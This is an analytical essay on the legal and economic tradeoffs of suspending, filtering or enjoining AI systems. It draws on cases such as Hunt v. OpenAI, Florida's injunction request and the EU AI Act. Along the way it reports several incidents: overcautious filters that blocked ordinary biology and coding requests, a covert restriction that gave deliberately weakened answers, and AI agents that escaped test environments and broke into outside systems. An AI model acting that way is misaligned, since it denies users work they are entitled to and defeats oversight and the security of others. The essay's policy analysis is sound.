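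Outages provide larger samples, though only for short interruptions. SMU, a university in Singapore, reports research that found stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume when ChatGPT was down. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports a 5.6% fall in trading volume among individual investors. These figures show that many people were relying on ChatGPT at the time, but less trading is not necessarily a loss, since some of the missing trades would have been mistakes. People also tend to wait out an outage, whereas a suspension with no end date forces them to find a replacement.

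Good figures for users' losses from the June 2026 suspension are hard to find. The losses were probably smaller than they would be for an established product, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic kept its other models running. The law firm Baker McKenzie later advised companies to plan for models becoming unavailable and to consider building in alternatives, which it called "potentially costly and inefficient". A company that builds in alternatives spends money on them even if there is never another suspension.

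### How a filter blocks harmless requests

A provider can narrow access instead of cutting it off, usually with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request and decides whether the main model may answer. The provider has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. In an invented example, a classifier scores a million requests, 100 of them harmful, on a scale from 0 to 100.

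| Blocks requests scoring above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 99 | 20,000 |

Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 20 stops 19 more harmful requests and blocks 19,000 more harmless ones. The lower cutoff is worthwhile if answering one harmful request is more than 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but not when it is to find a simple software flaw that any rival model could find.

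Anthropic set a very low cutoff for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

The biology filter was wider still. At launch, it blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and announced on August 7 that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

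That suggests a minimum for the false-positive rate. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. If it catches as many as before, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were for questions that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can safely answer. Some of the remaining 15% are also harmless, because the filter still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The update therefore helped scientists developing drugs much less than it helped students revising for exams.

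Anthropic defends the early launch by saying that it would otherwise have held the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. This is persuasive for people who never ask about biology. The early launch was worth little to biologists, though it took nothing away from them because they could still use the older models.

Anthropic initially hid another of its restrictions from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, it apologized and said it would make the restriction visible.

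A hidden limit does more harm than its share of traffic suggests. A user who sees that a request has been blocked can take it to another system, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days trying to make it work. The limit also affects the 99.97% of requests it doesn't apply to, because nobody can be sure that a poor answer wasn't deliberately weakened.

### Many small errors or one shutdown

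Suppose each of the invented chatbot's 100 million users sends ten requests a day, and losing the chatbot costs each user 50 cents a day, or 5 cents a request. When a filter wrongly diverts a request, a weaker model still answers it, so suppose the error costs the user 2 cents. An 18-day shutdown would cost users $900 million, and the table shows how long the filter would take to cost them as much.

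| Requests wrongly diverted | Cost per day | Time to equal the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 123 years |
| 1% | $200,000 | 12 years |
| 10% | $2 million | 15 months |

A filter is therefore much easier to justify than a shutdown. At a 1% error rate, it would cost $3.6 million over the 18 days. If it prevented 90% of a $5 billion harm, it would be worth using if the probability of danger was above 0.1%, while a shutdown would be worth using only above 18%. Even a filter that prevented only 10% of the harm would be worth using above about 0.7%.

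Whether to shut the system down as well depends on how much of the harm the filter stops. If it stops 90%, only $500 million of harm remains, and spending another $900 million to prevent that isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. If it stops only 10%, a shutdown could still prevent $4.5 billion of harm and is worthwhile once the probability of the danger reaches about 20%, almost the same threshold as with no filter. A regulator who learns that someone has bypassed a filter therefore needs to know how much of the danger the bypass lets through.

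The average also doesn't show how unevenly a filter's errors fall. A 1% error rate could mean that everyone loses one request in a hundred, or that one user in a hundred loses every request. Fable 5's biology filter was closer to the second. Most people would hardly have noticed it, but for a biologist it was almost as if Anthropic had never released the model. Complaints from such a small group are easy to overlook in a total, so a provider should report error rates by profession or subject as well as overall.

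### Who pays, and for how long

Users and their employers bear most of these losses, and restoring access ends only some of them.

| Loss | Who bears it | When access returns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed work | Users and their employers | They can catch up, except on missed deadlines |
| Slower learning | Mainly people acquiring new skills | They may catch up later |
| Time spent on workarounds and backups | Users and companies | The time is gone, and backups still need upkeep |
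| Lower share prices | Investors in exposed companies | No clear recovery within two months in Italy |
| Harmless requests blocked by a filter | People who work in the filtered subject | The loss continues until the provider adjusts the filter |

Compensation is unlikely to cover much of this. None of the Garante's nine measures required OpenAI to pay Italian users for the weeks they lost, and the later fine would not have gone to them. Anthropic did not mention refunds when it announced the return of Fable 5. A refund would have been small anyway. Eighteen days of a $20 monthly subscription is worth $12, however much the user's business lost, and users on a free plan would have received nothing.

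A short suspension can also lead to a lasting restriction. Programmers regained access to Fable 5, but the filter that Anthropic added to resolve the June dispute interferes with routine coding and debugging more often. The company did not say how much more often.

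## Who brings the case when there is no plaintiff

Helen Marsh asks for the order, swears to what happened, answers questions about it, tells the judge what protection she needs, calls the police if Paul Dyer disobeys, and can drop the case if she no longer wants it. When an AI system spreads a small risk over the whole public, or threatens a harm that has not happened yet, nobody is in her position. Different parts of her role are missing in each situation.

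| What Marsh does | If the danger is spread over the public | If the harm has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Swears to what she saw and heard | Each victim can swear to a small part | Nobody has seen the harm, so experts can swear only to tests and forecasts |
| Risks a perjury charge and hostile questions | Each victim who testifies takes the same risk | A wrong forecast is not perjury, though a lawyer can question the methods behind it |
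| Tells the judge which places and contacts the order should cover | Victims may want different things | Someone has to guess which features will matter |
| Reports a breach | Victims may not notice one | An employee of the provider may be the only witness |
| Can drop the case or ask a judge to end the order | No victim can settle for the rest | Nobody can say from experience that the danger has passed |

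The threat of a perjury charge deters lies about facts much better than false forecasts. If Marsh swears that Dyer shoved her on a night when he was in another city, his phone records could expose the lie. But if an expert swears that a model has a 10% chance of helping someone build a weapon, and nobody builds one, that doesn't prove the expert lied. The oath still covers which tests the expert ran and the results, so a judge should insist on those details.

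Marsh can stop going to court, which also protects Dyer. If they reconcile or she moves far away, she has little reason to keep returning. An agency or campaign group loses little by keeping an order in force, so it may keep renewing it after the danger has passed. A fixed end date therefore matters even more when no injured person brings the case.

### Who answers for the machine

Fear of jail is the main reason Dyer obeys, but an AI system has no such fear and can't come to court. A judge has to give the order to the provider, whose managers do have reason to fear punishment. This makes enforcement easier in some ways, because a company has a known address and its staff can switch off a feature without finding the users.

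A provider doesn't have the same interests as its users. If a court ordered a whole system withdrawn, millions of people would go unheard, as one man did when the court issued its order in *Doe v. OpenAI*. The provider might welcome a restriction because it fears being blamed for an accident, or because its competitors would have to stop too. Nobody in the courtroom would then argue for the users.

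Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit in which users accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit doesn't concern a court-ordered restriction, but subscribers like these would have a reason to oppose one. A separate lawsuit is too slow to help them against a three-week order, so they would need a chance to give the judge their estimate of C, the cost of a mistaken restriction, before the judge decides.

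### A petition on behalf of four "entities"

Seth Brunell tried to speak for an AI system in court. On March 4, 2026, he filed three motions in Vermont for an "emergency protective order" to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. According to the Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), he said he had identified four entities in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the planned changes would harm or destroy them.

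Judge Daniel Richardson denied all three motions the same day, mainly because Brunell lacked standing. Standing requires the person suing to have suffered an injury that the court can remedy, and the injury Brunell described was mostly to the entities.

The judge listed what Brunell had assumed without proving:

- the entities are autonomous beings with free will;
- they have rights that override OpenAI's right to control its own software;
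- they are capable of choosing Brunell to represent them; and
- the law allows him to bring a claim for them.

The judge did not decide whether the chat logs showed that such beings existed, because the motions would have failed either way. Courts generally don't let one person sue over another's rights. Brunell was also not a lawyer, so he could not represent anyone else in court.

Brunell claimed that he himself would be harmed by losing contact with the entities, and that the changes would disrupt a stream of income. The judge thought the harm to Brunell appeared to be financial, and therefore not irreparable.

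Vermont's rule for an ex parte order requires immediate and irreparable injury "to the applicant", which is hard to show in more ordinary AI cases. Suppose a security researcher swears, truthfully, that a chatbot is helping criminals attack hospitals. The injury will usually fall on other people, not the researcher. Marsh does not have this problem because she is both the witness and the person in danger.

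Richardson added that the claims needed at least a hearing where OpenAI could reply. He promised to schedule one once Brunell had served the papers, but no report of that hearing has turned up. The ruling shows that a judge can spot a weak ex parte request within hours, which the judge in the Letterman case failed to do.

### The attempt to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI as one of the people in danger. In May 2025 he asked a federal court to bar the company from offering its products in Hawaii, where he lives, until it adopted stronger safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI. He described his request as a pause rather than a permanent ban. One condition was that OpenAI restore an earlier commitment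 to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research.

The court never decided his first request for a temporary restraining order, because he replaced his complaint two weeks later and did not file a new motion with it. On September 17 it dismissed the new complaint for lack of standing. As US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains, a plaintiff in federal court has to show three things:

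- an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent;
- a link between that injury and what the defendant did; and
- a likelihood that a court ruling would remedy it.

Hunt failed on the first requirement because he listed only possible harms: AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had "the potential" to worsen inequality. The court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". It also found nothing to suggest that Hunt would suffer differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and it quoted a California judge who had told earlier plaintiffs that they were in a court of law, "not a town hall meeting". Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.

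Hunt failed on the third because of displacement. OpenAI pointed out that other companies would still offer similar products in Hawaii, and the court agreed that Hunt had not explained how an order against OpenAI alone would solve the problems he described. In the formula, displacement only raises the threshold, but under the standing rule it can end the case before a judge compares any harms. A plaintiff would do better with evidence of a dangerous flaw that only ChatGPT had.

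Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the US Supreme Court let a state challenge a federal agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though nobody could say how much regulating them would reduce warming. The Hawaii court answered that Congress had authorized that kind of challenge, but no statute gave Hunt a similar right. A legislature could make AI cases easier to bring by passing such a statute, though plaintiffs would still need a concrete interest of their own.

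The court dismissed Hunt's complaint but allowed him to rewrite four of his five claims. He filed again and renewed his request for an order, and on October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI replied that possible future harms were not injuries and that keeping it out of Hawaii would not remedy them, as Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports. No report of a later ruling, or of any order against ChatGPT in Hawaii, has turned up.

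Federal courts have applied the same rule to other plaintiffs. Inside Class Actions describes *Thele v. Google*, a July 2026 decision about a complaint that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant in people's email by default. The plaintiffs said that Gemini "could have" picked up medical or financial details, but the court held that this was not a concrete harm and that they needed to allege what Gemini had actually done. Even the federal government failed this test in April 2026, according to ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026). It lost a case meant to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies, because its injury depended on predicting the result of a lawsuit that the state had not yet filed.

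The rule is meant to stop courts from making policy at the request of bystanders, which is sensible, but it fits badly with a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error would do. Under the formula, a 5% chance of a very large harm can justify a short restriction, but a harm that unlikely is not "certainly impending". By the time a sudden disaster meets that description, a court may have no time left to prevent it.

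The strict version of the rule applies only in federal court. Hunt argued that Hawaii's state courts accept people with technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as plaintiffs, and the federal judge replied that federal courts require more. State courts may therefore be better for such cases.

### Florida's request for an injunction

State attorneys general can avoid much of the difficulty of finding an injured plaintiff, because consumer protection laws usually let them sue on the public's behalf without having been injured themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026. He accuses them of releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit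 Against OpenAI*).

Florida bases its suit mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also brings claims for negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a defective product without proof of carelessness), fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case went to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

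On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would apply while the lawsuit continues. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, called it an emergency request, but Walker and Lotz (2026) corrected their article, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, to remove the word "emergency". The table draws on Walker and Lotz's account and on *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

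| What Florida wants OpenAI to stop doing | Main support |
|---|---|
| Developing new models without independent safeguards | Incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and broke into other organizations' systems |
| Offering ChatGPT to minors | An allegation that OpenAI does too little to keep them out, and researchers' comments that ChatGPT had "no guardrails" for them |
| Collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act |
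| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy | OpenAI's public assurances |

Florida also wants ChatGPT to stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

The break-ins include attacks on the AI company Hugging Face and the coding service RubyGems, attempts on US government websites, and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. They are better evidence than anything Hunt had, because they happened and OpenAI has acknowledged several of them. A company has no reason to exaggerate this kind of failure. But if disclosures lead to injunctions, companies will have a reason to disclose less, and courts may have less of this evidence in later cases.

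Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number is much weaker evidence, because the incidents vary in severity and most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

The legal claims fit some of the requests much better than others. If OpenAI misled customers about safety, a judge could order it to change its advertising, but it is harder to see why that would justify stopping research on the next model. The public nuisance claim comes closer, but it concerns the release of ChatGPT in Florida, not the training of models that nobody there has used. A specific law supports the request about young children's data. The ban on minors would at least protect an identifiable group, whose parents could testify, and leave adults with access. It would still burden adults if OpenAI had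 to check everyone's age.

Uthmeier's lawyers argue that OpenAI has in effect already agreed to the injunction. They wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. But a chief executive can sincerely want all companies to slow down and still oppose an order that stops only his own.

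OpenAI took the same position in public. A spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that the company would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry. OpenAI had also recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had added safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, places the pause "after Florida's filing". That filing may be the June lawsuit, since Walker and Lotz had already mentioned the pause on the day of the September motion.

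The pause leaves less for an injunction to do, much as OpenAI's suspension of the user did in *Doe*. An injunction would mainly add an independent check on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI would otherwise decide for itself. Someone would have to specify who counts as independent and what they must check. An adequate safeguard is harder to describe to a judge than the street where Marsh works.

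The motion was still pending on November 12, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Reuters report. By then Florida had waited 45 days, about twice as long as the order in *Doe* was due to last. An attorney general can bring a case that Hunt could not, but Florida's motion has moved much more slowly than a request for a protective order would.

### Substitutes for the injured person

An attorney general can also get evidence that most private plaintiffs can't. Before opening a criminal investigation, Florida prosecutors read the chat logs of a man who shot people at Florida State University, whereas Doe had to rely on a screenshot of conversation titles. But an attorney general hasn't witnessed the harm and represents everyone in the state, including people who use the product harmlessly. In an ordinary lawsuit, a lawyer who represented both those users and the people harmed would have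 a conflict of interest.

A regulator can require tests and incident reports before it decides, and can watch for breaches afterwards. But the same office may both make the accusation and rule on it, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Claude in June.

A panel of experts is better suited to giving evidence than to bringing a case. Its members could swear to tests they had run themselves, which would help meet the first-hand rule in *Blazel*, and a provider's engineers could question them about those tests. But under *Hunt*, expertise alone would not give the members standing in federal court. A panel should also report disagreements among its members, because an average can hide them. If four experts put the chance of danger at 2% and one puts it at 40%, the average of just under 10% matches none of their estimates.

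Whistleblowers come closest to Marsh as witnesses. An employee who watched a manager ignore a failed safety test can swear to the date, the model and the manager's words, and takes a personal risk by doing so. General criticism is less useful. Hunt's article quotes Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI, saying publicly in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement could prompt an investigation, but a judge could not tell from it which product was dangerous or how. An employee may also know only one team's work, or resent a former boss, so the other side needs a chance to question them. Because the danger may not threaten the employee in particular, someone else would usually have to bring the case.

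Advocacy groups have started to bring these cases. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court on November 12. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and, according to Bot Mutiny, argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

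The suit avoids two of Hunt's problems. The groups say they were injured themselves because they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the threat from AI. Naming five companies also reduces displacement, because a user could not switch from ChatGPT to Claude. But stopping five companies at once would harm their users much more than stopping one, and laboratories outside the lawsuit could continue. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case as of November 13.

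Their evidence includes statements by the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Hunt had used the same remark and conceded that Altman was probably joking. The complaint also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Amodei was presumably serious, but a judge can't use 25% as the p in the formula because it is a forecast about AI as a whole over an unstated period. The judge would need the probability of a harm that the requested order could prevent while in force.

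### When a competitor or an official complains

Rival companies have the technical skill to find dangerous flaws and the money to go to court. Amazon, which also sells AI services, found the bypass in Claude Fable 5. A company can also get a fast order when it has suffered an injury itself. In late 2025 Cameo, which sells personalized videos, obtained a temporary restraining order that stopped OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for a feature of its video generator. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025) reports that the judge extended the order by 45 days because she would not be ready to rule before it expired.

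Cameo's injury was to its brand, so the order concerned a name. Relying on rivals as plaintiffs generally creates this problem, because a company's standing usually rests on lost business or a stolen secret, and an order that repairs that injury may do nothing about a danger to the public.

Elon Musk and his company xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok, have lost several such disputes with OpenAI. Musk asked a federal court to block OpenAI's possible conversion to for-profit control while his lawsuit continued, but the judge refused, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. In May 2026 a jury ruled against him in a $150 billion case against OpenAI and Altman, NY Daily Record (2026) reports. The next month Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had encouraged new employees to reveal trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade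 Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. None of these defeats proves that Musk sued for tactical reasons, since people often lose sincere lawsuits too.

A tactical case could be profitable, though. In a hypothetical example, a competitor expects to gain $20 million in new business if a court takes another company's chatbot offline for four weeks. Asking for the order costs $1 million, and the competitor thinks it has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is $2 million, so filing is profitable even if the competitor believes the chatbot is harmless. If the competitor had to post a bond and expected to forfeit $20 million of it after winning a baseless order, filing would no longer be profitable.

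The competitor's $20 million comes from users who switch to its product, so it gains most when switching is easy. If people with harmful plans can also switch easily, the order does little for public safety. A judge should therefore be more suspicious of a rival's complaint when the rival sells a close substitute with the same ability.

An official can gain from filing even if the judge refuses the order. A politically motivated attorney general could choose an unpopular company, announce a sweeping request shortly before an election, and later drop it in return for a small concession. The company would still bear the legal costs and the damage to its reputation. No reporting on the Florida case shows that Uthmeier acted for such a reason, and a political motive would not make the break-ins he cites any less real.

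A judge is unlikely to discover a complainant's motives in a few days, but can change what the complainant stands to gain. If a company wants a competitor's model restricted because of an ability its own model also has, the judge can ask whether the company would accept the same restriction. A company worried mainly about the ability would have good reason to agree.

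## Emergency powers and the safeguards that limit their errors

Government officials can close a mine, stop trading in a company's shares or ban a product before anyone gets hurt, without waiting for someone in Helen Marsh's position to ask. This solves the problem of the missing plaintiff, but it also removes a check on mistaken orders, because the same official who fears the danger decides what to do about it. Lawmakers and courts have added safeguards to make up for this, and a law on interim restrictions for AI could borrow them.

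### Orders that end by themselves

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days if it believes this is necessary to protect investors and the public interest. It can do so without receiving a complaint, getting a judge's approval, or hearing from the company first. If a tiny company announces a cure for cancer and its share price triples overnight, the SEC can suspend trading in the morning and investigate the claim afterwards.

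The ten-day limit protects the company only if the SEC can't keep renewing the order. In 1975 and 1976, the SEC issued 37 consecutive orders suspending trading in Canadian Javelin shares for over a year. Samuel Sloan, an investor who had traded the shares, sued the agency. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not extend a suspension by issuing new orders on the same facts.

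A trading suspension can also do damage after it ends. Some shares trade outside the stock exchanges, through brokers who publish prices. After a suspension, a broker generally has to review current information about the company before quoting a price for these shares again. If no broker does this, shareholders may find it very hard to sell.

A ten-business-day limit would have shortened the June 2026 directive against Anthropic by only a few days. But the company would have known the end date from the start, and Commerce would have needed new facts to continue the restriction. The SEC's experience also suggests that the harm from an AI restriction could outlast the order. A business that has rebuilt its software around a competing model might not switch back when the order lapses, so a provider could permanently lose customers over a two-week suspension.

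### A hearing for a ship's owner

If a ship's operator doesn't pay for fuel, or the ship damages a dock, US maritime law lets the injured party sue the ship itself. This is useful when the owner is a shell company on another continent. The claimant files a sworn complaint, a judge reviews it, and a federal marshal can hold the ship in port. Unlike an SEC suspension, ship arrest requires a claimant with a specific loss, but it shows how a court can act against property first and hear from its owner soon afterwards.

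Anyone who claims an interest in an arrested ship has a right to a prompt hearing. The burden of proof stays on the party who sought the arrest, who has to show why the court should keep holding the ship even though someone else asked for the hearing.

A rule like the maritime one, which covers "anyone who claims an interest", would help the users of an AI system. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the man who lost his account had no automatic right to speak. Under such a rule, he could have appeared, and so could a hospital that relied on a model the government wanted to withdraw. A court could not hear from 100 million users separately, so it would have to appoint someone to speak for them.

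A shipowner can also post security, such as a bond, and sail away while the lawsuit continues. This works because the claimant wants money, and a bond secures payment as well as the ship does. It would not work for a dangerous AI system, since a bond can't stop a cyberattack. The nearest equivalent would be a substitute safeguard. For example, a provider might offer to have employees check every request of a certain kind, and the judge could let the system run on that condition until the hearing.

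Suing a ship is a way to reach the owner's property, and it doesn't give the ship rights. That kind of suit would not have helped Seth Brunell, who asked a Vermont court to protect four "entities" in OpenAI's software.

### Who pays for a mistake

An injunction bond covers the defendant's losses if the order is mistaken, but it costs the applicant money even if the order is right. The applicant buys the bond from a surety company, which asks for a deposit and a fee, according to *Injunction by Noticed Motion*, a Sacramento County Public Law Library guide for people without lawyers.

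Federal court rules exempt the US government from posting a bond, and an agency that issues its own emergency order doesn't post one either. This safeguard therefore doesn't restrain the government, the party most likely to withdraw a whole AI system.

Congress could instead make the government pay the provider's losses whenever the feared danger turned out to be absent, but this would make officials too reluctant to order withdrawals. Suppose an official sees a 20% chance that the invented chatbot with 100 million users is dangerous, just above the 18% threshold that justifies withdrawing it. In four out of five such cases, there would be no danger. If the provider lost $300 million in sales each time, the agency would expect to pay $240 million per order. Because it would receive nothing for the disasters it prevented, it would have a financial incentive to leave dangerous systems online.

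A narrower rule could require payment only when officials ignored evidence or kept an order in force after tests had cleared the system. Someone would still have to decide whether officials had done either. When the two sides settle, as Anthropic and Commerce did in June, nobody makes that decision, so the company isn't paid.

### Penalties for false claims

US copyright law allows online material to be restricted quickly without a judge. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send a website a notice claiming that a video infringes its rights. Websites usually remove the video, because prompt removal protects them from being sued over it. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the website then generally restores the video 10 to 14 business days later unless the copyright owner goes to court.

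Anyone who knowingly makes an important false statement in a takedown notice is liable for the damage it causes. In 2007, Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song, and she sued under this rule. A federal appeals court agreed that, before sending the notice, Universal had to consider whether the video used the song lawfully. But it held that an honest belief that the use was unlawful would protect the company, even if that belief was unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the removal.

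Proving that someone lied about an AI system would often be even harder. A claim such as "this model can help a novice make a nerve agent" is partly a prediction, and a competitor could sincerely make it on poor evidence. A penalty for false complaints would work better if the law required complainants to state facts that others can check, such as the exact requests they sent, how many attempts failed and whether they sell a rival product. A company that reported its one successful attempt and hid 200 failures could then face a penalty for the omission.

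Heavy penalties would also deter honest people. An employee who reports a failed safety test may have seen only part of the evidence and can't afford years of litigation. A reasonable compromise would be to punish individuals only for knowingly lying, but to punish companies, which can pay for proper tests, for recklessness as well.

Copyright law's rule for restoring videos may be more useful than its penalty for false complaints. If a provider cut off a user because of a private complaint, the law could require it to restore the account after two weeks unless the complainant had asked a court for an order. Paul Dyer could then use an invented complaint to cut Marsh off for two weeks, but not indefinitely.

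### Reasons in writing and a limited area

A federal mine inspector must order people out of an area after finding a condition there that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it. The order must describe the danger and the area in detail. If the roof of one tunnel is cracking, the inspector names the tunnel and describes the cracks, and miners elsewhere can keep working. The operator knows what to repair, and a reviewing body can later check whether the cracks were there.

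An equivalent order against an AI model would state what the model can do, who tested it and how, and what change would end the restriction. Officials would then find it harder to change their reason if the first one failed. The June directive gave no such explanation, and the problem has continued. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's later framework for AI models as de facto licensing. As of October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

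Officials sometimes have good reason for secrecy, because publishing a working bypass would teach attackers how to use it. They could give the full reasons to the provider and a judge, and a shorter version to the public. A bigger risk is that written reasons become a formality, as they could on the Illinois protective order form, which let a petitioner justify secrecy by checking a box.

Limiting an order's scope is harder for an AI system than for a mine. A cracked mine roof threatens the people under it, so an order can close that area. But a model uses the same skill to find software flaws whether they will be repaired or exploited. An order that tries to allow repairs but prevent attacks will block some repairs and miss some attacks.

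### The European Union's powers

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains several powers to restrict AI. Under Article 79, a national regulator with sufficient reason to think that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the regulator can impose a provisional ban in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally have three months to object.

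Article 79 gives the company a chance to fix the problem first, so it is slower than the power Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection law. It would be better suited to a hiring tool that discriminates against women than to a flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send it a formal alert when they have reason to suspect that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. This gives experts a recognized way to raise an alarm without showing that they were injured. Tamlyn Hunt's expertise did not give him that option in Hawaii. The alert doesn't restrict anything by itself, but the Commission can respond by demanding documents and testing the model.

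Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. The Commission can require risk-reduction measures only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Restricting or withdrawing a model is a harsher step, yet the article doesn't repeat that condition for it and applies only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still demand strong reasons for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

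The provider generally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards, much as a judge does with an ex parte order. Article 93 sets no expiry date for these measures, so a provider that disagreed with one would have to persuade the Commission to lift it or sue.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Opening an investigation would still leave the Commission several steps away from imposing a restriction.

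### The American bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed several emergency powers over AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. The table combines the comparison in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) with details from the sponsors and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Proposal | When the government could restrict a model | Who decides |
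|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | It presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | It poses a "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Always, until it has approval for release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of the bill's triggering events occurs | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | It poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | The federal government |

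The FRONTIER Act resembles the protective order procedure most closely. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the bill since July. In the July text, published as Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order would go through these stages:

1. An independent organization that checks a large developer's safety measures finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.
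2. The Secretary makes a "preliminary determination" and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for an expedited hearing, it ends seven days after the Secretary's decision on that request, if that is sooner.
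4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary needs a written finding with facts and reasons. The resulting final order lasts 90 days.

Delay hurts the government under this design, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is still in force. If the Secretary hasn't ruled on the developer's request by day 45, the restriction ends. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, which is close to the rule in *Sloan*.

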